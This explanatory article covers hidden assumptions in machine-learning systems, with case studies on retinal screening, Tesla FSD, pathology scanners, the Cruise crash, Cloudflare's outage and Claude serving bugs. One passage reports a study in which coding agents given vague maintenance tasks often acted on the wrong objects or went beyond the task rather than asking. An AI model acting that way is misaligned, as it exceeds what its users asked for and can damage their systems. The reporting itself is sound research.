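# Unstated assumptions that machine-learning components make about the system around them

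## What a learned component assumes, and why its failures are quiet

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include a classifier that scores chest X-rays in a hospital and the language model inside an agent, a program in which the model chooses actions and carries them out by sending requests to other software. Sensors and other programs supply a learned component's input, and people or machines act on its output, so the output is fit for use only while certain conditions hold outside the component. For example, a component may depend on a thermometer working, its readings arriving in Celsius, and patients resembling those in the training data. These conditions are the component's interface assumptions.

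Software engineers faced the same problem long before machine learning became common, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them. Learned components make the problem harder because their assumptions are seldom written down, and when an assumption fails, the component usually still returns an answer that looks like any other.

### The world and the machine

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, distinguished the machine from the world in a 1995 paper called *The World and the Machine*. The machine is the computer and the software that developers write for it. The world, or environment, is the part of reality in which the customer wants something to happen. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates the difference with a lift. The customer wants the car to come when a passenger presses a button and to stop level with the floor. The program has no direct access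 to the car's position or speed, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson calls these events and states shared phenomena because they belong to both the machine and the world. Everything beyond them, including where the car stops, depends on facts about lifts.

Two of the facts on Jackson's list show how much the program depends on them. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. If the motor stops while it is raising the car, the car rises another 8 inches before it halts. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car 0.25 inch below the floor, which is close enough to step across. If the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches instead, the same program, with no bug in it, stops the car 3.75 inches above the floor.

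The general relation is usually written like this:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification, which describes what the machine does at the shared phenomena. D is the set of domain assumptions, which describe what holds in the world whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so R holds in every situation where D and S both hold. (Jackson's version is E, S ⊢ R, with E for environment.) Software that satisfies S perfectly does not guarantee R if D is false. Jackson adds that R must follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment, which gives engineers a test. If an engineer's argument that a system is safe needs another fact about the world, that fact is an assumption missing from D.

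Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, works through another of Jackson's examples, this one with a real accident behind it. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing and is dangerous in the air, so the requirement is to enable it only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway". It can sense pulses from the wheels, so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if the pulses are on. Two domain assumptions close the gap:

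- D1: the pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The wheels aquaplaned, D2 was false, and the software withheld reverse thrust, as its specification required. The aircraft overran the runway. Two people died, and 56 were injured according to Kang and Shaw (2024) in *tl;dr*. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed. But testing the software against its specification, however thoroughly, would not have exposed this problem.

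Kang and Shaw also cite a National Academies study that traced only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. Because the study dates from 2007, the figure describes software that people wrote by hand.

### What changes when training replaces programming

Kang's course slides, *Requirements and Risks*, apply the relation to a lane-keeping system in a car. R is the requirement that the car not veer out of its lane. D includes accurate sensors, a working steering wheel and a driver who responds to warnings. S specifies that the controller computes the right steering command and that the lane detector accurately identifies lane markings in the image. A programmer can write down and test the controller's part of S, but nobody knows how to write the detector's part in terms of pixels, which is why the team trains a model.

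According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training data specifies what correct functioning means for a learned component, and this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. The data doesn't specify what the component should do with inputs far from all the examples.

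A programmer can state a function's preconditions, the conditions that must hold before it runs, and make the program stop when one fails. A trained model also has preconditions, but they are only implicit in its training data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to use snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The system relied on the assumption that bears stand in snow, which no engineer had chosen.

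A made-up example shows the mechanism in full. A model estimates the probability of fever from one number, the body temperature x:

p = σ(2(x − 38)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on readings in Celsius produced the constants 2 and 38. A patient at 37.0 gets σ(−2), about 0.12, and a patient at 39.0 gets about 0.88. Then the hospital changes its thermometers, and the same healthy patient's temperature arrives as 98.6, in Fahrenheit. The model computes σ(121.2), which differs from 1 by roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵³, so an ordinary computer stores it as exactly 1. There is no error message, because 98.6 is a valid number and the arithmetic is right. S still held, but the requirement failed because the assumption "x is the patient's temperature in degrees Celsius" was no longer true.

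This is a quiet failure, meaning that the result is well-formed and plausible but wrong, and no error appears. A loud failure produces an error, a crash or a refusal. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the mistake, because the healthy patient now gets a more extreme score than any true fever would. A rule that refers only doubtful cases to a doctor would therefore refer none of these. Staff might soon notice that the model reports a fever in every patient on the ward. If the mistake were reversed (training in Fahrenheit, readings in Celsius), the model would clear everyone, and the mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

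A line of code that stops the program before the model runs if x is below 30 or above 45 would expose the Fahrenheit failure. It would not catch a worn probe that reads one degree low. A patient at 38.5 would then be recorded as 37.5, which looks plausible, and the score would drop from 0.73 to 0.27.

The National Academies explain that a model can only partly recognise unfamiliar input by itself, because a deep network learns to represent only the aspects of its input that the training task required. So if a new kind of object differs from the old ones in a respect that never varied in training, the network may represent it as something familiar.

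Assumptions get lost in programmed software too. Kang and Shaw point out that most conventional components are opaque in practice, since developers use them without much documentation and without reading the code. De Florio's *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which first flew in 1996 with guidance software reused from Ariane 4. That software stored horizontal velocity as a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. This was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 was faster. The value overflowed in both copies of the guidance unit, and the rocket destroyed itself some forty seconds after lift-off. Nothing in the code recorded the assumption or tested it. The failure was obvious and ruinous, but an engineer who checked the code could at least have found a variable with a known size, whereas a trained network has no variable for an assumption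 such as "sharp images from this camera".

### What a test score leaves open

Developers normally judge a model by its score on held-out data, which are examples from the same collection that they kept out of training. If every temperature in the collection is in Celsius, every temperature in the test is too, so the score cannot show that the model depends on Celsius. *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, a short forum post, makes the more general point that problem statements in machine learning often assume all data comes independently from one unchanging distribution. This is known to be false of the world, but researchers make it true in the laboratory by sampling their training and test sets at random from one fixed dataset.

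D'Amour and colleagues (2020) describe a further problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models with equally strong held-out scores. In their main experiment, described by D'Amour and Heller (2021) in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, they trained fifty image classifiers with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the examples. The fifty had practically the same accuracy on the standard test. On some tests with blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted images, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean ones. The spread on the clean images was very small, so this does not mean the models differed wildly in absolute terms.

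The medical results matter more to anyone who installs such a model. When models that detect diabetic eye disease were tested on images from a camera type absent from training, their performance varied more from seed to seed than the standard test suggested. So a developer who picks one of these models unknowingly chooses how much it depends on the camera. In a model for skin conditions, overall performance was stable across seeds, but performance on particular skin types was not. D'Amour and Heller describe the cause as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

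In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority (2025)* includes variation between random seeds in the statistics for comparing models, so it takes stronger evidence to call one model better than another. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers (2026)* tests image classifiers on a second dataset with entirely different classes. Conventional measures on the first dataset predicted the results only weakly, but some measures of how the network arranges its internal features predicted failures well, so the original data may give more warning of failure than the score does. Higher accuracy also doesn't reliably make a model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Across the 56 models in *One Model, Many Behaviors (2026)*, detection improved with accuracy up to an ordinary baseline of about 76%, then tended to worsen,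 apparently because some of the training methods that raise accuracy also push familiar and unfamiliar inputs closer together.

Increasing a language model's size helps reduce the variation between random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in seed and found that the larger ones became more similar again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words and content words. However, models that agree with one another can still share a false assumption.

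With language models, part of the specification moves from the training data into the prompt, the instructions that a developer writes. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and left some out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather. When the model version changed, compliance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% for omitted requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because the models followed each instruction less well as the list grew. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably follow long instructions better, but how they handle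 unstated requirements can still change from one version to the next.

Gaps in an instruction do more harm when the model acts as well as answers. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and varied only how clearly the instruction named the action, the target and the setting. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs touched the wrong object or did more than the task needed. (The paper's introduction counts only runs in which the agent acted.) The instructions were vague by design and the agents ran without a human to confirm each step, so these are not rates to expect in everyday use. The agents could have stopped to ask, but mostly they did something plausible instead.

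### Mismatched parts and hidden dependencies

Parts that work individually can still fail to fit together. *Architectural Mismatch*, a 1995 paper by David Garlan, Robert Allen and John Ockerbloom, describes their attempt to build a software design tool from four existing packages. They expected it to take about one person-year, but it took nearly five. Each package worked, and the problems came from what each assumed about the others. Several, for example, were built as if they alone held the program's main control loop. Hardly any of these assumptions were documented.

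Twenty years later, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the machine-learning version in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Compilers and similar tools can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but few tools did the same for data. A model may use a signal that another team produces and can change at will. If that signal has always been slightly miscalibrated, training will have fitted the model to the error, and the model will get worse when the other team corrects it, even though everyone involved has done their job properly. A Carnegie Mellon study later catalogued mismatches of this sort, and one line of work tries to prevent them with contracts, which are written pairs of assumptions and guarantees precise enough to check.

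### Four sources of assumption

The conditions that matter come from the sensors, the upstream software and data, the operators, and the place of use. The fever model is small, but it depends on all four.

| Source | What the fever model needs | A failure that still yields a normal-looking score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The reading tracks the patient's temperature | A worn probe reads one degree low |
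| Upstream software and data | Every value is a real reading in Celsius | A records system fills a missing reading with 0, and the score is almost 0 |
| Operators | Nurses measure at the right moment and act on the score | A nurse measures just after the patient has taken a drug that lowers fever |
| Place of use | Patients resemble those in the training data | A ward for the very old, where a serious infection may raise the temperature only a little |

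Sensor assumptions are often about what a signal stands for. Jackson's example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where a panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and someone had treated this as the valve's position. Easterbrook's example involves both operators and place. The same password system can work well in an office and fail completely in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

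Conditions from any of the four sources can also be true at first and stop being true later. Tastes and populations change, attackers deliberately break assumptions, and sometimes the system itself changes the world it learned from. Kang's slides give predictive policing as an example of this last problem.

### Unstated, false or unchecked

When an assumption fails, the repair depends partly on whether anyone had written it down, because an unwritten assumption has to be identified before anyone can check it. Nobody had written down the assumption that failed in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that shut the machine down in certain faulty states. The Therac-25's designers replaced them with software and reused code that had seemed free of faults. In De Florio's reading, the code had seemed that way only because the interlocks masked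 its errors, and no record of those episodes reached the new design. The machine gave massive overdoses that killed or seriously injured several people.

An assumption can also be stated explicitly and still be wrong. D2 in the Warsaw example, as Easterbrook sets it out, is a clear sentence that any reader can dispute, and it is false on a wet runway. Jackson warns that statements about how the world will behave once the system is running are especially prone to this error, because a new system changes traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are hard to predict. Code that tests the software against such a statement will pass, so catching the error takes someone who knows runways.

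In the remaining situation, which looks the most harmless, the assumption is documented but no code checks it. The manual for the fever model gives the input as "temperature in degrees Celsius", the hospital has read it, and for years the readings match. When the new thermometers arrive and report in a different unit, the scores are wrong from the first patient, even though the manual still lists the correct unit for the model.

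## Cases where sensors did not deliver what the model was built for

A learned component may not get the sensor input it was built for, and software can detect some causes more easily than others. A sensor fails when it stops working or loses its calibration. It degrades when it keeps sending readings that carry less information than usual, as a camera does when it points into a low sun. A sensor can also work as its maker intended but record a scene that the software was not designed to handle.

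Outright sensor failure is usually the easiest problem to catch, because engineers expect hardware to break and build checks for it. Early on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco issued a recalibration request for its right front camera. Technicians cleaned the sensors, ran calibration tests and closed the job before noon. That night the car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Investigators found no evidence of a sensor fault, according to the technical review that the car's operator, Cruise (2024), filed with a California regulator.

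### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. When Google brought a screening model to Thailand, the country had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. Until then, a nurse photographed the patient's retinas, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. Google's model was meant to grade the photographs during the visit.

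The model had already done well in a large test that used only gradable images, meaning photographs clear enough to judge. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 such images from Thailand's national screening programme. A score on these images does not measure how often a clinic will produce a gradable one.

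Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). A retinal camera needs a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark, but most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken fully. Many photographs came out dim or blurred, and the system rejected about a fifth of all the photographs. Because its quality threshold was strict, these included some that nurses felt able to read themselves.

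The clinics had to refer patients with rejected images to an ophthalmologist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some of them discouraged patients from taking part. The share of patients affected may also have been higher than the share of images rejected. If one photograph in five is rejected and screening needs a usable photograph of each eye, 20% of patients are affected when rejected photographs always come in pairs, and 36% (1 − 0.8²) when each photograph fails independently.

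The component failed visibly, which was safer than guessing. Blur and darkness are properties of the image, so the component could detect them from its own input, and it did. The designers had misjudged how often this would happen and who would be burdened by it. Google changed the procedure around the model in response. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and that clinics stopped referring these patients automatically.

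These findings describe an early deployment. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients screened in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people travelled because of a bad photograph.

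### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes the car while a human driver remains responsible. It relies only on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and, with that change, sent its cars a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor. So Tesla had identified the assumption that the cameras can see the road and built a check for it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether the check works.

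NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, with one death and one injury, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall. NHTSA concluded in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

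The death occurred in Arizona on 28 November 2023, when a Model Y with FSD engaged struck a 71-year-old woman at speed. She had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in the sun's glare. Tesla settled with her family in June 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026).

A late alert is close to no alert. Research cited in the Cruise review suggests that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds when an easily identified hazard appears straight ahead, and that an unexpected hazard at night takes them 2 to 3 seconds. At 65 mph a car covers about 44 metres in 1.5 seconds, before the brakes have done anything. (Whether a supervising driver is watching the road at all is a separate problem, which also arose in the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle in 2018.)

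The software could, in principle, have detected much of this from its own input, because glare saturates part of the image and fog flattens its contrast. But a car hidden by fog and an empty road in fog can produce nearly the same image. The vehicle detector finds no vehicles in either, so the monitor has to detect the fog itself, early enough for the driver to act. Radar would have provided a second measurement to compare with the camera images.

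The monitor also appears to be a learned component with its own assumptions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training data for two versions of its "vision failsafe". It also asks for each version's trigger threshold and for the counts of correct and false alarms.

The false alarms matter because clear conditions are much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving involve dangerous glare. A monitor that catches 90% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in only 2% of the others gives 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones. More than two thirds of its alerts are then false, and drivers complain or start ignoring them. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts, but the monitor then misses more of the glare.

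NHTSA's questions suggest it suspects such a trade-off. It asks for details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections or needless braking in poor visibility. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about relying on cameras alone.

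Tesla has changed the system since the fatal crash. It began work on an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA is still asking which cars have this method and how well it works.

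The case remains unproven, and NHTSA itself calls the defect "alleged". Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, especially when the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, as NHTSA (2026) reported when it opened the engineering analysis. There is also no comparison with how often human drivers crash in the same glare. However, NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have hidden some crashes. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, and by early December 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

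### When a laboratory changes its scanner

Pathologists increasingly examine stained tissue slides as scanned images on a screen. Two scanners can produce sharp, correct images of the same slide that differ slightly in colour. A pathologist hardly notices the difference, but a model may have learned to depend on the colours of the scanner that supplied its training images.

*A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* measured this for models that grade atypia, which is how abnormal the cells look. The score was F1:

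F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A model's F1 score for a grade is 1 if it makes no mistakes, and is lower if it wrongly assigns cases to that grade or misses cases that belong to it. When images came from a Hamamatsu scanner instead of an Aperio one, the baseline colour model's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderate atypia and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe atypia. A laboratory that switched from Aperio to Hamamatsu would have lost most of the model's ability to identify severe cases, without getting an error message.

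Removing the colour had mixed results as a repair. With one greyscale method, two models scored 0.37 and 0.45 on severe atypia from the new scanner, far above the colour baseline, but they did no better than the baseline on moderate atypia. Another greyscale method did worse on moderate atypia, scoring 0.24.

The effect of changing scanners also depends on the model. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* took eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses, all stained at one hospital, and scanned them on three machines, so differences in staining could not explain the results. The researchers trained classifiers on top of several foundation models, which are large networks that other groups had already trained on broad collections of images. When a classifier was trained on images from one make of scanner and tested on images from another, accuracy dropped noticeably with CONCH-v1.5, Virchow,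 PRISM and ResNet50 but held up well with TITAN and UNI-v2. The study had only 112 cases, so a larger one could change this ranking.

Changing the scanner barely affects some models. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a model that outlines tumours had Dice scores between 82.9% and 84.6% on one group of patients whose slides went through five different scanners. The Dice score applies the F1 formula to the area of overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. Outlining a tumour may depend less on fine colour than grading its cells does, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle that.

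These were all controlled tests, so they document no harm to patients, but they do show that detecting a change is different from knowing whether it matters to a particular model. Software can easily detect a change of scanner, since image files usually record the machine that made them, and statistical tests for drift can detect a shift in colour. But the same new colours would disrupt a classifier built on Virchow and barely affect one built on TITAN.

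To find that out, a laboratory has to compare the model's outputs. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends running a subset of slides through both the old and the new system and checking that the final diagnostic results agree. It treats a new scanner model as a major change that calls for comprehensive re-validation, while a replacement scanner of the same model needs only a more limited check. In ultrasound too, models trained on one manufacturer's images often perform much worse on another's, and worse still on handheld devices, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*.

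### The Cruise collision

The Cruise taxi in San Francisco had several kinds of sensor, including cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash on the night of 2 October 2023. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the lane next to the taxi's, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path.

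| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | The taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the taxi's path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | Tracks her only intermittently and does not brake |
| −0.25 | The taxi is about to hit her | Detects occupied space ahead and starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a collision on the side of the car |
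| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | Selects a pullover to the outermost lane |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off and drags her, reaching 7.7 mph | Briefly detects her legs but does not track them |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel is out of step with the others | Enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest about 20 feet further on | Remains stopped |

The crucial mistake was the side impact. When the collision detector registers a contact, it works out the location from where the car was tracking objects just beforehand. This assumes that the sensors can see an object right up to the moment the car hits it. The pedestrian was lying so close and so low that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar sensors that the detector relied on. Only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The tracking data therefore put her beside the car, and the software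 treats a side impact as less severe than a frontal one. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for moving out of traffic. (Cruise blacked out much of the detector's description, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of it came from training.)

Cruise's collision software treats any struck object that is not a vehicle as a person, so it made no difference that the car had stopped recognising the woman it struck as a pedestrian. The designers had no similar safeguard for uncertainty about where she was. A second false assumption, that the map was correct, also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

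Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi had ample evidence of the problem in its own input. Its software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute and then lost her a few feet from the car, and a person who disappears at that distance is probably still there. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Exponent agrees about the camera and adds that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on.

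Exponent and Koopman differ more over the first impact. Exponent calculates that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely only by requesting braking almost as soon as she landed in its lane, and concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the danger was visible earlier. Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her, the paths the taxi predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision. The software compared each path with the taxi's own but did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other.

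A much simpler check ended the dragging. Her body was resisting the car's motion, which made the wheel-speed readings diverge. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car without identifying the cause. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

The pedestrian suffered severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the state's motor vehicle department said the company had not disclosed the dragging. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

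The recall notice describes the defect using one scenario, a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Koopman proposes a broader rule, that after a collision a car should not move until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving. Stationary robotaxis block traffic, which San Francisco had criticised Cruise for. But the rule would also cover accidents that designers have not anticipated, because it depends only on whether the software can locate the people it was tracking a moment earlier.

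## Cases where upstream software or data changed

The people who maintain the software upstream of a learned component change it for their own reasons. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions stopped most core traffic for about three hours on Cloudflare's network, which sits between many websites and their visitors. It was Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

### The Cloudflare outage

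Cloudflare uses a learned model to give each request to its customers' websites a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent the request. A low score means a probable bot, and customers can write rules that block low-scoring requests. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits of a request that go into the score. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sends it to its whole network, because the people who run bots keep changing tactics. Cloudflare (2025) published a report on the day of the outage that traces the failure from one program to the next:

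1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to database permissions. Users already had implicit access to some underlying tables in a database called r0. The change made this access explicit, so that the system could apply limits to each user and keep one bad query from affecting everyone else.
2. Users could now also see descriptions of the r0 tables. The query behind the feature file asked for the columns of a table with a certain name but did not specify a database, because engineers had assumed that only one database would ever appear in the answer. The query now returned the r0 columns too, as duplicates.
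3. The feature file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, which would give only 120, and does not explain the difference.)
4. The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserves memory for the features in advance and allows for at most 200. The larger file exceeded this limit, and the bot-detection module failed.
5. At 11:28, the first visitors to customers' websites got errors.

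Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time, so the bad file reached both. The new proxy crashed because its code detected that the file was too large but could not handle the resulting error, and visitors got an error page. The old proxy kept running without an error and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people, while websites without such rules were unaffected.

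The crash was much easier to detect than the wrong scores. An automated test caught it at 11:31, whereas the older proxy still returned a score for every request and produced no errors for a monitor to count. But the crash also did more damage. It disrupted Cloudflare's storage and login services, and at 13:05 engineers reduced the impact by moving both back to the older proxy. A request for stored data presumably doesn't need an accurate bot score, so for the storage service a wrong score was better than a crash. For a shop that blocks bots, wrong scores could be worse, because the shop loses customers and has no error to investigate.

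The 200-feature limit was there to control memory use. It did not test whether the features were correct, so a file with 150 features, including the same kind of duplicates, would have passed.

Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering. The permissions change was spreading gradually through the database cluster, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the change. Every five minutes, the network could therefore receive either a good file or a bad one. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, describes how the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. If half the cluster had the change and each query ran on a random part, the chance that six files in a row were all good or all bad would be 1 in 32.

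An internal fault usually lasts until someone repairs it, while attacks often come in waves. Cloudflare's engineers also knew of a recent series of very large attacks, and the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down at the same time. The alternation ended once every part of the cluster was producing bad files. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and by 14:30 they had replaced it with an earlier version.

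Gradual deployment normally limits a bad change to a few machines. Here it limited the change to part of the database, but a file from that part still went to the whole network.

### Three faults in the servers that run Claude

A language model depends on the software that delivers requests to it and turns its calculations into text. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software around the models made some of their answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) lists the dates and the affected models, but it gives the share of traffic affected only for the fault in routing requests.

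| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; last repairs on 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Improbable tokens appeared in answers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| The most likely token could disappear | From late August; last reversals around 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

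The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, up to a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers balanced work between servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low rate of misrouting can affect many users. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going astray (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and some users had a series of poor answers while others had none.

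The improbable tokens came from a configuration mistake on servers with Google's TPU chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

A bug fix led to the disappearing token. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes lost the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations at two levels of numerical precision, which could rank different tokens as most likely. In late August 2025, they deployed a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed a bug that the workaround had been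 hiding in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "Lyon" 0.06 and all other tokens a combined 0.04. If the server mistakenly drops "Paris" and rescales the rest, it will output "Lyon" about 60% of the time, in an otherwise fluent sentence, even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

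Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, for example, a model might normally answer 80% correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points. No one would notice this, because the standard error, which measures the score's random variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 points. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is probably noticeable, but only if the evaluation runs on the live system and goes through the faulty router. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run evaluations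 continuously on the live system.

User reports were hard to interpret too. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

The developer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code) and Anthropic's reliance on still more evaluation. A unit test can check an exact condition, such as that the server never discards the most likely token, without the noise of a benchmark. But it might still have missed this bug, which came and went depending on the batch size, the operations that ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were switched on.

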